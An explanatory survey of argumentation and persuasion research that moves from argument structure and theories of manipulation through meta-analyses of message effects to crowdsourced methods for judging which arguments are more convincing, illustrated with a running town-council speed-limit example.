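# What makes an argument persuasive, and how persuasiveness is modelled

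## What counts as an argument and what counts as persuasion

Computational argumentation is the study of arguments in natural language with formal and statistical models. It draws on computer science, linguistics and philosophy, and its applications include writing support, argument search engines and machines that debate. Part of the field studies why some arguments change people's minds while others that are at least as well reasoned do not, a question that goes back to Aristotle's work on rhetoric. Researchers now also ask how well a model can predict which arguments will succeed. Both questions depend on what counts as an argument and what counts as success.

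### The parts of an argument

Suppose a resident writes to the town council: "The council should lower the speed limit on Mill Road from 50 to 30 km/h. Children cross it on their way to school, and a child hit by a car is much less likely to die at 30 than at 50."

The first sentence is the claim, the statement that the resident wants the council to accept. The other sentence contains two premises, which are reasons or pieces of evidence for a claim. An argument is a claim supported by at least one premise. Without the premises, the letter would only state an opinion. *Scientia Potentia Est* (Lauscher, Wachsmuth and colleagues, 2021) makes the same distinction between opinion mining, which covers what people think, and the study of arguments, which covers why they think it.

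The two premises in the letter depend on each other. If no children crossed the road, the collision figures would matter much less, and if speed made no difference to the injury, the children's route to school would be irrelevant. Lawrence and Reed (2019), in *Argument Mining*, call such an argument linked. If the resident had added that slower traffic is quieter, that premise would have supported the claim independently, a pattern Lawrence and Reed call convergent.

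But the resident's letter never says that drivers will slow down once the sign changes, and if they don't, no child is any safer. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin used the word warrant for the reason why a premise supports a claim. In everyday arguments the warrant often goes unstated, usually because the arguer thinks it too obvious to mention. Lawrence and Reed note that leaving an assumption out can also add rhetorical force or hide the fact that the argument is unsound. Arguments generally have more than one unstated assumption, and the resident also assumes that the children's safety is worth a slower drive.

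A shopkeeper on Mill Road who opposes the change can go after any of these parts.

| Part | The resident's letter | The shopkeeper's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The council should lower the limit to 30. | The limit should stay at 50, because ambulances use Mill Road to reach the hospital. |
| Premise | Children cross Mill Road on their way to school. | The school moved its gate to another street last year. |
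| Premise | A car at 30 is much less likely to kill a child than a car at 50. | Those figures come from adults hit by older cars. |
| Unstated assumption | Drivers will slow down if the limit drops. | Drivers already ignore the limit of 50. |

Lawrence and Reed, following the philosopher John Pollock, would call the remark about ambulances a rebutting attack, because it supports a position incompatible with the claim. The remark about drivers who ignore the sign is an undercutting attack. It breaks the step from premises to claim, which removes a reason for the lower limit but gives no reason to keep the higher one. A councillor who accepted it might still want slower traffic on Mill Road and vote for speed bumps.

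### True, logically good, convincing, persuasive

People praise an argument as "strong" or "good" for at least four different properties.

Truth is a property of single statements. The statement that children cross Mill Road is either true or false, and someone could check it by counting them. The claim about what the council should do is harder to check, because reasonable people who agree on all the facts may disagree about it.

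Logical goodness is about how well an argument's premises support its claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) gives the strictest standard. An argument is deductively valid if the conclusion (the entry's word for the claim) cannot be false when the premises are true, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. Few letters to a council would meet this standard. The looser standard for everyday arguments is cogency, which *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017) divides into three requirements. The premises must be acceptable (the audience could rationally believe them), relevant to the claim, and together sufficient to draw it. Cogency requires premises to be acceptable rather than true because the truth is often unclear, so a cogent argument can rest on a premise that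 later turns out to be false.

Convincingness is how convincing readers judge an argument to be, whether or not it changes their own view. Researchers measure it by asking readers. Persuasion is a change that a message causes in someone's belief, attitude or behaviour. For example, an argument for a lower speed limit might lead a councillor to believe the collision figures (a belief), favour the lower limit (an attitude) or vote for it (a behaviour). Any one of these can happen without the others. The persuader is the person who argues, and the persuadee is the person whose view the argument is meant to change.

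The communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe defines persuasion more narrowly, as a successful and intentional effort to influence someone's mental state through communication while that person remains free to choose. *Must Read* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025) describes this definition as widely adopted. The broader definition is easier to use in experiments, because a questionnaire can record that a view has shifted but not what the writer of the message intended.

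A made-up case shows that an argument can have some of the four properties without the others. Campaigners print two leaflets and give each to 200 residents, picked at random. Leaflet A contains the resident's argument with accurate figures. Leaflet B reports that a boy died on Mill Road in March, which never happened. Readers rate A's convincingness at 7.1 out of 10 on average, and B's at 5.8. Support for the lower limit starts at 40 percent in both groups and rises to 42 percent among readers of A and 49 percent among readers of B. Leaflet A has true premises, better reasoning and higher ratings, but leaflet B changed more minds. A reader can give an anecdote a low rating and still be influenced by it, and a reader who already favoured the lower limit may give A full marks without changing their view.

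A valid argument can also fail to persuade. "The limit should be lower because it should be lower" is formally valid, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out about question-begging arguments in general, but it would persuade nobody.

In practice the properties do overlap. Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017), in *Argumentation Quality Assessment*, found that when people simply compare arguments with one another, their verdicts correlate with ratings based on theories of good argument. Convincingness and persuasion are also related. A meta-analysis, *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, pooled 40 results and found a correlation of 0.41, after a correction for measurement error, between how effective people judged a message to be and their attitude on its subject. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect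 one.) This moderate correlation is across people, so it does not establish that the message with the better ratings persuades more. Among the leaflet readers, those who dislike fast traffic would probably give higher marks to whichever leaflet they got, and would also be keener on the lower limit. The correlation would then be positive even though the leaflet with the higher marks persuades less.

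### Argument quality

Argument quality is how good an argument is by a stated standard, which has to be stated because there are many. The 2017 taxonomy by Wachsmuth and colleagues has 15 dimensions, including overall quality, grouped under three aspects. Cogency is the logical aspect. Effectiveness, the rhetorical aspect, is success in persuading a target audience, and it includes clarity of language, the arguer's credibility and the appeal to emotion. Reasonableness, the dialectical aspect, is how much an argument helps resolve a disagreement. The resident's letter would score higher on reasonableness if it answered the point about ambulances before the shopkeeper raised it. According to *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025), researchers still adopt this taxonomy most often, and *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same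 three aspects to compare arguments in pairs.

Persuasiveness is therefore one part of an argument's quality. *Argument Quality Assessment in the Age of Instruction-Following Large Language Models* (Wachsmuth, Lapesa and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 83 papers, cites researchers who reject the idea that a good argument is simply one that persuades. Some of them judge arguments by whether they help people reach agreement. One group counts a newspaper editorial as good if it challenges or supports the reader's stance.

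Readers also disagree about quality, often for reasons that training would not remove. Wachsmuth and colleagues give the example of a contributor to a debate website who opposes censoring *Huckleberry Finn* because Mark Twain captured everyday Midwestern English. The point is plainly relevant, but its effectiveness may depend on the reader. Someone without an African-American background may accept it readily, while a practised reader may want a clearer logical connection. An average rating hides such differences, which is a reason to be careful with any single score for an argument.

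### Persuasion by reasons and manipulation

Leaflet B persuaded people with a lie, and most people would call that manipulation. Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from coercion and from rational persuasion, in which the persuader offers reasons and lets the other person weigh them. They disagree about where manipulation begins. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sorts most of the rival accounts into three groups, each of which has trouble with ordinary cases.

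On one account, manipulation bypasses reason. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum hold that it is hidden influence, which the target does not notice and could not easily notice. This covers a surgeon who steers a patient towards an operation by quoting a 90 percent survival rate instead of a 10 percent death rate. It leaves out nagging and guilt trips, which the target usually recognises. Widening the account to all non-rational influence would include too much. Photographs of a crash may frighten drivers into slowing down without telling them anything new, and it is far from obvious that showing them is manipulation.

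Other philosophers regard manipulation as tricking someone into adopting a false belief, an unfitting emotion or a bad reason. Leaflet B clearly qualifies. A neighbour who sincerely believes the story about the boy and repeats it is a harder case. The neighbour is not manipulating anyone if manipulation requires the influencer to regard the belief as faulty, but may be if the belief only has to be faulty. The trickery account also leaves out peer pressure, which the pressure account was designed to cover. The pressure account places manipulation somewhere between rational persuasion and coercion, depending on how bad the persuader makes the consequences of refusing, but it does not cover a well-told lie. Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure covers the cases better but does not explain what the two have in common.

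A persuader can mislead even with accurate information by choosing which facts to present. A few philosophers, including Robert Nozick, have argued that even a rational argument can infringe a person's autonomy when its purpose is to persuade.

This dispute matters for measurement because surveys before and after the leaflets measure the same thing for A and B, a change in opinion. O'Keefe's condition that the persuadee stay free to choose rules out threats but does not clearly rule out lies. A large change in opinion is therefore not evidence that anybody weighed a reason.

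### What computational argumentation does

Lauscher and colleagues divide the field into four areas, all of which can be applied to the letter about Mill Road. Argument mining finds the claim and the premises and works out which supports which. Argument assessment labels or scores the letter, for example as in favour of a lower limit, about safety, and fairly high in quality. Argument reasoning deals with what the text leaves out, such as the assumption about drivers, and with fallacies, which are arguments that look legitimate but are not. Argument generation produces new text, such as the shopkeeper's reply.

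Persuasiveness is one of the notions of quality covered by argument assessment, and it matters for argument generation when the new text is meant to persuade. It features less in the field's standard tests than one might expect. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) combines 46 tasks from 33 earlier datasets. Nine of the tasks concern quality, including picking the better of two arguments, rating an argument as low, medium or high, and deciding whether a claim needs revision. None of the nine uses a record of whether a reader changed their mind as the right answer. Researchers have had to get such records from other sources, such as ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it.

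Four technical terms recur in this work. A statistical classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to give new cases one of a fixed set of labels, such as "convincing" or "unconvincing" for a paragraph. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, which can write arguments, judge them and hold conversations. A prompt is the text a user gives a language model to work from. One prompt in *ArgBench* is an instruction to judge whether revising a claim could improve it, and to answer with one of two words. Post-training follows a language model's general training and shapes how it behaves. Ajjour and colleagues tested models with a prompt alone and after post-training on other argumentation tasks.

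### Four places to look for an explanation

If the council lowers the limit after reading the letter, the reason could be something in the message, such as the figures, the order of the points or the plain wording. It could be the persuadees, since a councillor with a child at the school needed little persuading. The source may have mattered, if the resident is a surgeon who treats crash victims. Or the exchange between the parties may have decided it, because the shopkeeper raised the ambulances at a public meeting and the resident had a good answer ready.

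Communication scholars have long divided the subject in a similar way. Bozdag and colleagues begin with William McGuire's scheme of speaker, message, receiver and channel, and end with a 2022 framework by James Druckman, who sorts studies of persuasion by their actors, treatments, outcomes and settings. Druckman includes outcomes because two studies of the same message can produce different results if, for example, one measures votes and the other measures attitudes.

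Research on arguments has focused more on the message than on its context. In the 2024 survey by Wachsmuth and colleagues, about 60 percent of the papers on what influences an argument's perceived quality dealt with features of the argument, such as its length or structure. The rest dealt with its context, which includes the audience and the debaters. One likely reason is that texts are easier to collect than facts about the people who wrote and read them.

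The four vary together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Surgeons probably quote more figures than other residents do, and councillors probably give surgeons more credit whatever they write. A researcher who compared only the texts of a thousand letters to councils might well conclude that figures persuade, when part of the effect came from who signed the letters. Separating the two effects would require sending the same letter under different names.

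## Theories of why arguments persuade

Suppose a councillor reads the letter about Mill Road and decides to vote for the lower limit. A theory of persuasion has to explain how the letter led to that decision. The older theories come from rhetoric and logic, and mostly describe what a persuader can put into an argument. Around 1980, psychologists began to propose models of how readers process an argument.

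### Aristotle and the New Rhetoric

In the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle names three means of persuasion that speakers create in the speech itself. Logos is the argument. Ethos is the character the speaker displays, since listeners more readily believe someone who seems sensible, decent and well disposed towards them. Pathos is the emotion the speech arouses, which matters because angry people judge differently from calm ones. In the resident's letter, the collision figures are logos. A line about years spent treating injured children would be ethos, and a description of a child's funeral would be pathos.

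Aristotle also advised speakers to leave out premises that listeners can supply. Rhetoricians call this kind of argument an enthymeme, and many have thought it persuades better because the audience completes the reasoning.

Aristotle's triad is useful for sorting appeals, and researchers still use it that way. *Persuasion Index* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) groups 15 measurable features of wording under the triad's three headings. The triad is less useful as a theory, because it does not predict which appeal will work, on whom, or how well. Hoeken (2019) reviewed meta-analyses of persuasion and concluded that communicators can get small to medium effects through any of the three appeals, but almost any other result would also have been consistent with the triad.

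In *The New Rhetoric* (1958), Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca argued that a persuader begins with what the audience already accepts, including its values and how it ranks them, and tries to transfer that acceptance to the claim. *Decoding persuasion* (Bassi, Fomsgaard and Pereira-Fariña, 2024) summarises this as the strategic use of the audience's values and beliefs. For example, a council that puts children's safety above drivers' convenience already accepts most of what the resident needs to argue for slower traffic, but one that cares most about the shops would need a different argument, perhaps that slower traffic brings in customers.

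This account predicts that arguments matched to an audience's values should persuade better than unmatched ones. O'Keefe (2010), in *The Argumentative Structure Of Some Persuasive Appeal Variations*, found this pattern in four lines of research on differences between people. In one, watch advertisements worked better on Americans when they promised that the watch would help its owner stand out, and better on Chinese audiences when they promised that it would help its owner fit in. O'Keefe regards the general finding, that people respond more to consequences they find desirable, as perhaps the best-supported generalisation about persuasion, while admitting that it sounds rather obvious.

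### Toulmin's parts and Walton's schemes

In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), Stephen Toulmin divided an argument into six parts. Each part can be read as an answer to a question a listener might ask.

| Part | The listener's question | Mill Road |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What should I accept? | The council should lower the limit. |
| Data (the premises) | What are you going on? | Children cross the road on their way to school. |
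| Warrant | How does that support the claim? | Where children cross, a lower limit saves lives. |
| Backing | Why should I believe the warrant? | Deaths fell in towns that lowered their limits. |
| Qualifier | How sure are you? | Almost certain. |
| Rebuttal | When would it not hold? | If drivers ignored the new limit. |

Toulmin described how people justify claims, not how listeners change their minds. Communication researchers nevertheless used his model to test whether stating the warrant makes an argument more persuasive. Stating it gives listeners one more thing to attack, while omitting it lets them fill the gap themselves, as in an enthymeme. Munch, Boller and Swasy tested both approaches with consumer advertisements. O'Keefe (2002), in *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct*, pooled 18 studies, including theirs, of how fully a message spells out its support,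 and found that the fuller versions were more persuasive.

Douglas Walton catalogued the common patterns of everyday argument, called argumentation schemes, and attached critical questions to each. The letter about Mill Road is an argument from consequences. It argues roughly that if the council lowers the limit, fewer children will die, that this would be good, and that the council should therefore lower the limit. This scheme is very common. O'Keefe's 2010 paper cites a study of 20 public information brochures, all of which used it, while only six appealed to an authority.

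An argument from consequences is not deductively valid, but Walton holds that it gives a reason to accept the claim provisionally, until someone raises a critical question that the arguer cannot answer. The critical questions for this scheme are how likely the consequences are, what evidence there is that they will follow, and whether there are opposite consequences to consider. The shopkeeper has in effect asked all three. If drivers already ignore the limit of 50, the benefit is less likely. The complaint that the figures come from adults hit by older cars concerns the evidence, and the delayed ambulances are a bad consequence to weigh against the good one.

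Walton's questions are those a reasonable listener would ask, but a tired listener may ask none of them. Bayesian accounts also assume a reasonable listener, and measure an argument's strength by how far it should change that listener's degree of belief. If real listeners are at all like reasonable ones, a persuader should still do better by answering likely objections in advance than by ignoring them.

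### Weighing the arguments or relying on cues

The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo built their elaboration likelihood model around the fact that nobody has time to study every message they receive. Elaboration means thinking about the issue and the arguments, and how much of it a person does depends on motivation and ability. For example, a councillor whose child attends a school has a motive to read a letter about it closely, but can't do so if they open it two minutes before the vote.

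People who think hard about a message take what Petty and Cacioppo call the central route, where their change in attitude depends on the balance of their thoughts for and against it. People who think little about the message may change their attitude by the peripheral route, through cues such as an expert's signature. In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) include food and pain among these cues, because an attitude can shift when its object becomes associated with something pleasant or unpleasant.

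Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model is similar. *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken, 1980) describes two ways of processing a message. People who process it systematically examine its arguments, while people who process it heuristically apply a simple rule, such as that experts are usually right or that people generally agree with people they like. Rules save effort but lead to more mistakes, so the model predicts that people will examine the arguments when being right matters to them and use rules when it does not. Chaiken's heuristics are learned from experience, so the model explains less about the effects of bare associations with food or pain.

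Both models predict that the quality of the arguments will matter more to people with a stake in the issue, and that the source will matter more to people without one. Petty and colleagues tested this on 145 students at the University of Missouri. Each student heard a recording arguing that seniors should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject to graduate. Half were told that the university was planning changes for the following year, which would affect them, and half that the changes were ten years off. Half heard eight strong arguments and half heard eight weak ones. The researchers said the recording was based on a report by either a class at a local high school or a commission led by a Princeton professor.

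The quality of the arguments made more difference to the students with a stake in the matter, and the source made more difference to the others. The expert source won significantly more agreement only among the students without a stake. This pattern was predicted, but the result for the source only just reached statistical significance (F = 3.92, where about 3.91 was needed). The effects of the source and the arguments were also hard to separate, because strong arguments raised the students' rating of the source's qualifications from 4.9 to 7.6 out of 11, while describing the source as an expert raised it only from 5.7 to 6.8.

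Chaiken had found much the same a year earlier. Students read an interview in which a university administrator either praised or insulted undergraduates, then gave two or six arguments for a proposal, such as sleeping much less than eight hours a night. Students who expected to discuss the topic later were more persuaded by six arguments than by two, whether or not the administrator was likable. Those who expected to discuss something else were more persuaded by the likable administrator, regardless of the number of arguments. Chaiken also telephoned the students about ten days later, and the results supported the idea that opinions based on the content last longer.

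Petty and colleagues objected that the number of arguments may itself be a cue, because a reader can notice that a message has six arguments without thinking about any of them. They therefore used eight arguments in both of their messages. In *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann later found the same crossed pattern with magazine advertisements in which either sports celebrities or ordinary citizens endorsed a product.

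### What makes a strong argument strong

Petty and colleagues chose their arguments with a pretest. They took strong arguments from those that had mostly prompted favourable thoughts, and weak ones from those that had mostly prompted counterarguments. This is a sensible way to test whether people are thinking about the arguments, since only those who are should react differently to the two sets. But the method cannot explain why some arguments persuade, because "strong" already means something close to "persuasive to people who think about it".

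O'Keefe suggests that strong and weak arguments differ largely in how desirable the promised consequences are. In this line of research, a typical strong argument for the exam was that graduates would get better jobs and higher starting salaries. A typical weak one was that enrolment would increase, which is probably of little interest to students. Such an argument can count as weak even if it is true and well supported. In the 1981 experiment the evidence also differed, with the strong messages relying on statistics and the weak ones more on quotations and personal opinion. The students with a stake in the exam responded to the content, but the prospect of better careers may have persuaded them rather than the quality of the reasoning.

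### How much the wording of a message matters

Hundreds of experiments have compared two versions of a message that differ in one respect, such as whether the writer states the conclusion. Reviewers usually express the difference as a correlation, r, between the version people received and how persuaded they were. An r of 0.10 is small. If half of all readers ended up supporting the message's position, an r of 0.10 would mean 55 percent support among readers of the more persuasive version and 45 percent among readers of the other.

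O'Keefe's 2002 paper uses such comparisons to test whether arguing openly makes a message less persuasive, and finds that on the whole it does not. Messages that stated their conclusion were more persuasive than messages that left the audience to draw it (r = 0.10, 17 studies), and there was no sign that this depended on the audience's education or prior opinions. Naming the sources of information also helped (r = 0.07, 13 studies), although nearly all the sources in those experiments were good ones. Spelling out the supporting argument helped a little more (r = 0.14).

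The effect of two-sided messages, which mention the case against the claim, depends on whether they refute that case. Those that did were more persuasive than one-sided messages (0.08, from 42 studies), while those that left it standing were less persuasive (−0.05, from 65 studies). Pooling all 107 studies without this distinction would show no difference. The resident should therefore mention the ambulances only with an answer ready.

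O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) collected 30 meta-analyses, each comparing two versions of a message, which covered 1,149 studies and about 280,000 participants. The median effect was r = 0.10. They also calculated prediction intervals, the range in which the effect in a new, similar study should fall 95 percent of the time. For 28 of the 30 comparisons, the interval included both positive and negative values, so the version that is more persuasive on average will sometimes be less persuasive.

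| Choice | Effect sizes pooled | Mean r | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided rather than one-sided | 107 | 0.00 | −0.28 to 0.27 |
| Statistics rather than a story as evidence | 16 | 0.04 | −0.31 to 0.39 |
| Naming sources | 13 | 0.07 | −0.11 to 0.25 |
| Stating the conclusion | 17 | 0.10 | −0.19 to 0.37 |
| Spelling out the support | 18 | 0.14 | −0.11 to 0.37 |
| Strong rather than weak arguments | 13 | 0.19 | −0.08 to 0.44 |
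| More evidence rather than less | 31 | 0.23 | 0.04 to 0.40 |

Only two choices have intervals that stay above zero. One is giving more evidence, and the other is a sales technique in which an odd phrase, such as a price in pennies, comes just before the pitch. Even strong arguments are not reliably more persuasive than weak ones, which is surprising given how researchers pick them.

O'Keefe and Hoeken looked for conditions under which these choices have large effects that averages over all sorts of people and topics would hide. Taking the most favourable condition for each choice raised r by a median of only 0.06, and taking the most favourable pair raised it by 0.07. Larger effects are still possible, because only nine of the 30 choices had enough studies to examine pairs, and reviewers had mostly coded obvious conditions, such as the sex of the audience, rather than subtler ones.

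These figures measure the difference between messages, so two versions of a letter can both be very persuasive and still differ very little. The figures also help explain why findings in this field so often fail to replicate. A study needs about 780 participants to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an r of 0.10, but the median study had 161.

Kock, Jørgensen and Rørbech (1998) complain instead that experiments vary one thing at a time, while countless things vary at once in real political debate.

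### Fourteen kinds of political argument

An experiment on metaphor typically compares a text that contains a metaphor with one that does not, on a single policy. Blumenau and Lauderdale (2021), in *The Variable Persuasiveness of Political Rhetoric*, tested whether such results carry over to other policies. They took 12 British issues, including fracking, a sugar tax and a third runway at Heathrow, and 14 rhetorical elements, such as appeals to expertise, metaphors and attacks on opponents' motives. For each combination they wrote one argument for the policy and one against, adapting speeches from Parliament where they could, which gave them 336 arguments. In June 2019 they showed 3,317 people a pair of arguments on each of four issues and asked which was more persuasive, with "about the same" as a third option.

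Their statistical model gives every argument a strength. Leaving ties aside, it assumes that

log-odds that argument A beats argument B = strength of A − strength of B

so that an argument with a lead of 1 wins about 73 percent of the time. The strength of an argument then has three components: how attractive people find its side of the issue, the average for its rhetorical element, and whatever is peculiar to that one argument.

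Appeals to expertise were the most persuasive on average, followed by arguments about costs and benefits, while metaphors and attacks on motives were the least persuasive. Blumenau and Lauderdale find this fairly encouraging, since people seemed to prefer substance to striking language. However, the middle of the ranking is very uncertain, and appeals to national greatness, which need not contain any evidence, came third. There is also some doubt about first place, since the estimated probability under the model that expertise is the strongest of the 14 elements is 0.53.

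Arguments of the same type differed in strength far more than the types themselves did. Comparisons with other countries were among the strongest arguments for nationalising the railways and among the weakest for extending surveillance powers. Some appeals to expertise were among the weakest arguments in the experiment. Of the other features Blumenau and Lauderdale checked, including readability and emotional language, only length had a clear effect. Longer arguments did somewhat better.

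These findings concern how convincing people find arguments, and people may be wrong about what would change their minds. In February 2020 Blumenau and Lauderdale therefore showed 6,600 new people the strongest arguments on one side of a policy issue and the weakest on the other, then asked whether they were for or against the policy. On all 12 issues, support was higher when the strong arguments were the ones in favour. The gap was largest for the sugar tax, at 19 percentage points, and tended to be larger where the first experiment had predicted it would be. The experiment compared two opposite sets of arguments, so it did not measure the effect of either set compared with no arguments at all. But it indicates that arguments people rate as more persuasive also tend to move opinion more, which the correlation of 0.41 across individual readers could not establish.

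### Which theories can turn out wrong

Aristotle's triad of ethos, pathos and logos and Toulmin's parts of an argument are vocabularies, so no experiment could refute them, but advice based on them can be wrong. For example, the evidence is, on average, against the idea that audiences are more persuaded when they draw the conclusion themselves.

Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca's account is testable only if researchers find out beforehand what the audience accepts. Otherwise anyone can explain a failed argument by saying the audience must have rejected a premise. In experiments, messages matched to a culture's values have been slightly more persuasive on average, but not reliably (r = 0.07, with a prediction interval from −0.22 to 0.36). Blumenau and Lauderdale's results also count slightly against the account, because arguments that did well in one group tended to do well in others, whatever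 people's age, education or past vote.

The prediction drawn from Walton's critical questions has held up better. Arguments are more persuasive when they refute an objection than when they ignore it, and when they offer more evidence. These effects are also small, and the experimenters did not design the studies with Walton's schemes in mind.

The dual-process models predict a crossed pattern like the one in Petty and colleagues' experiment, but the pattern has not always appeared. A doctoral dissertation, *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, describes the results of tests with this kind of involvement as "somewhat unstable". This may be partly because "involvement" has, as Johnson and Eagly argue, meant different things in different research traditions. Petty and colleagues gave students a stake in an exam, while Chaiken led them to expect a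 discussion, which may make people care more about how they come across. Pooled experiments also did not support the elaboration likelihood model's prediction that the choice between one-sided and two-sided messages should depend on whether the audience is already favourable.

In *Cognitive Processing of Persuasive Message Cues*, Stiff proposed a rival theory based on Daniel Kahneman's elastic capacity model, in which people have more attention available when a task demands it. If this is right, a councillor who studies the figures closely may also take full account of who signed the letter.

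The elaboration likelihood model is hardest to test when researchers use it to explain a result they already have, because it allows the same feature to serve as a cue, count as an argument, make people think harder or bias their thinking. Suppose a surgeon signs the letter. If the signature sways councillors who only skimmed the text, it was a cue. If it sways those who read closely, they took the surgeon's experience as evidence. If it has no effect, they must have been weighing the arguments, and if it loses votes, it made them read more carefully and notice how weak the arguments were. Earlier research had found that expert sources could help, hurt or make no difference, and Petty and Cacioppo wanted a theory that could explain all of these results. As a result, some version of the model fits whatever the councillors do. For a fair test, researchers would have to state in advance which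 role the signature will play, and measure how much the councillors are thinking separately from how they vote. Chaiken went some way towards this by secretly timing the students as they read and asking them to list their thoughts.

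## Judging which argument is more convincing

The experiments described so far compared between two and a few hundred messages. A statistical model needs thousands of labelled examples to learn which arguments succeed, and the cheapest way to get them is to have people, called annotators, judge arguments. Annotators do not report any change in their own views, so their labels record convincingness, which Gong and colleagues treat as a different outcome from attitude change.

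Researchers can ask annotators either to judge which of two arguments is more convincing (a pairwise comparison) or to judge one argument at a time.

### Comparing arguments in pairs

Habernal and Gurevych (2016), in *Which argument is more convincing?*, had annotators compare pairs of arguments because they thought a score for a single argument would depend too much on the annotator's own beliefs. They took arguments from two debate websites, on questions such as whether schools should make physical education compulsory. They treated each side of a debate as a separate topic, which gave them 32 topics. From each topic they drew 25 to 35 arguments at random, each 10 to 110 words long, and paired every argument with every other on the same side, so annotators never had to choose between opposing sides. The resulting dataset, UKPConvArg1, contains 16,927 pairs.

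Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, judged each pair. They could pick either argument or call a tie, and they had to write a short reason. The instructions told them to set aside their own position and not to judge whether the arguments were true. Workers following these instructions would not have marked Leaflet B down for inventing a death on Mill Road.

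Some crowd workers click at random, so Habernal and Gurevych filtered the results. They used MACE, a program that estimates from the votes alone how reliable each worker is and which answer to each pair is probably right. They dropped the 5 percent of pairs with the least certain answers. They also read the workers' written reasons and rejected 1,161 judgments from workers who had pasted the same text repeatedly, argued for their own opinion or written nonsense. That left 16,081 pairs, including 3,289 ties.

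Habernal and Gurevych did not report a standard agreement statistic, because other researchers had disputed whether such statistics suit crowdsourcing. In a pilot study, they instead found that the highest-ranked worker on each pair matched the estimated answer 93.5 percent of the time. This figure overstates the agreement, because the estimated answers already gave the most weight to the highest-ranked workers.

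### Testing whether preferences are transitive

Ranking arguments by convincingness requires transitive preferences, meaning that if annotators prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. This could easily fail. A might beat B for its statistics, B might beat C for its better writing, and C might beat A for getting to the point.

To test this, Habernal and Gurevych drew each topic as a graph, with an arrow from the more convincing argument in each pair to the less convincing one. Circular preferences appear as loops in such a graph. They added the pairs one at a time, starting with those that had the most reliable support, and discarded any pair that would have completed a loop. To measure support, they counted votes against the estimated answer ten times as heavily as votes for it.

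An average topic had 529 pairs, of which MACE had removed 26 and another 103 were ties. Of the 400 that remained, Habernal and Gurevych had to discard 35, or about 9 percent. When they began with the least reliable pairs instead, they discarded 60, which suggests many of the loops came from careless labels. Including the ties raised the number discarded from 35 to 132, so people seem to judge which argument is better more consistently than whether two are equally good.

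The final set of 11,650 pairs contains no loops because the procedure removed them. It had to remove few pairs, which suggests that preferences are mostly transitive.

### Turning comparisons into scores

Habernal and Gurevych ranked 1,052 arguments by running PageRank, an algorithm known from web search, on these graphs. A common alternative is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each argument a score s and assumes that

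P(a beats b) = exp(s_a) / (exp(s_a) + exp(s_b))

Suppose 20 residents compare two letters in favour of a lower speed limit on Mill Road, and 15 of them prefer letter a to letter b. The estimated probability that a beats b is 0.75, so the odds are 3 to 1. Under the model these odds equal exp(s_a − s_b), so the difference between the scores is ln 3, about 1.10. Only differences matter, because adding the same number to every score changes none of the probabilities. With just 20 votes the estimate is rough, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 2.1.

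The model can also predict comparisons that nobody has made. If letter b beats a third letter, c, by the same margin, then a is 2.20 ahead of c. That gives odds of 9 to 1, so about 18 residents in 20 should prefer a. Adding the margins is a stronger assumption than transitivity, which only requires that a beat c. The model of 336 British political arguments in the previous section has the same form, apart from its treatment of ties.

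If residents split 10 to 10 between two letters, the model gives the letters equal scores, whether every resident found the choice hard or all the parents preferred one letter and all the shopkeepers preferred the other.

### The reasons annotators gave

To find out what "convincing" had meant to the workers, Habernal and Gurevych (2016), in *What makes a convincing argument?*, split the workers' written reasons into about 70,000 short units, each making one point about one argument. They had crowd workers classify 26,000 of these units into 19 categories. That was too many to choose from at once, so those classifying answered a series of simpler questions that led to a category. They saw only the reasons, not the arguments.

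Habernal and Gurevych then removed units that explained nothing or were too specific to the topic, which left 17 categories. They also removed units that contradicted one another, such as one calling an argument off-topic and another calling the same argument on-topic. The final dataset has 9,111 pairs, about half of them with a single label. To check the labels, they showed new workers the original arguments with two sets of labels, one real and one partly scrambled. On the 235 pairs they kept for this check, the workers picked the real set 82 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

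The most common label by far was that the winning argument had more detail, facts, examples or reasons, or better reasoning. This fits the experimental finding that more evidence is more persuasive. However, the label is so broad that it covers both an argument with one extra statistic and an argument with sounder logic.

The losing arguments had more basic problems. In 3,710 pairs the loser had exactly one label:

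| Problem with the less convincing argument | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Off-topic, not an argument, or nonsense | 1,651 |
| Weak reasoning or doubtful facts | 1,203 |
| Poor language or presentation | 856 |

Many of these comparisons are therefore of little use for understanding what separates a good argument from a slightly better one. One worker admitted they stopped reading an argument at the spelling "cuhz". Others may also have been put off by the spelling but given a more respectable reason, such as the evidence, since people do not always know why they prefer one text to another.

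### Scoring arguments one at a time

Comparing every pair of arguments soon becomes impractical. A thousand arguments on the same side of a question make 499,500 pairs, while judging each argument on its own takes only a thousand verdicts. This mattered to researchers at IBM, who were building a service to collect arguments from large audiences and pick out the best.

Toledo, Gretz and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment*, had annotators judge arguments both individually and in pairs. They collected 6,257 arguments of 8 to 36 words from debating clubs and from people attending their events. For each argument, 15 to 17 annotators answered yes or no to whether, setting aside their own opinion, they would recommend that a friend preparing a speech on the topic use it exactly as it stood. The argument's score was the share who said yes. Separately, for about 14,000 pairs,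 annotators chose the argument they thought most people would prefer.

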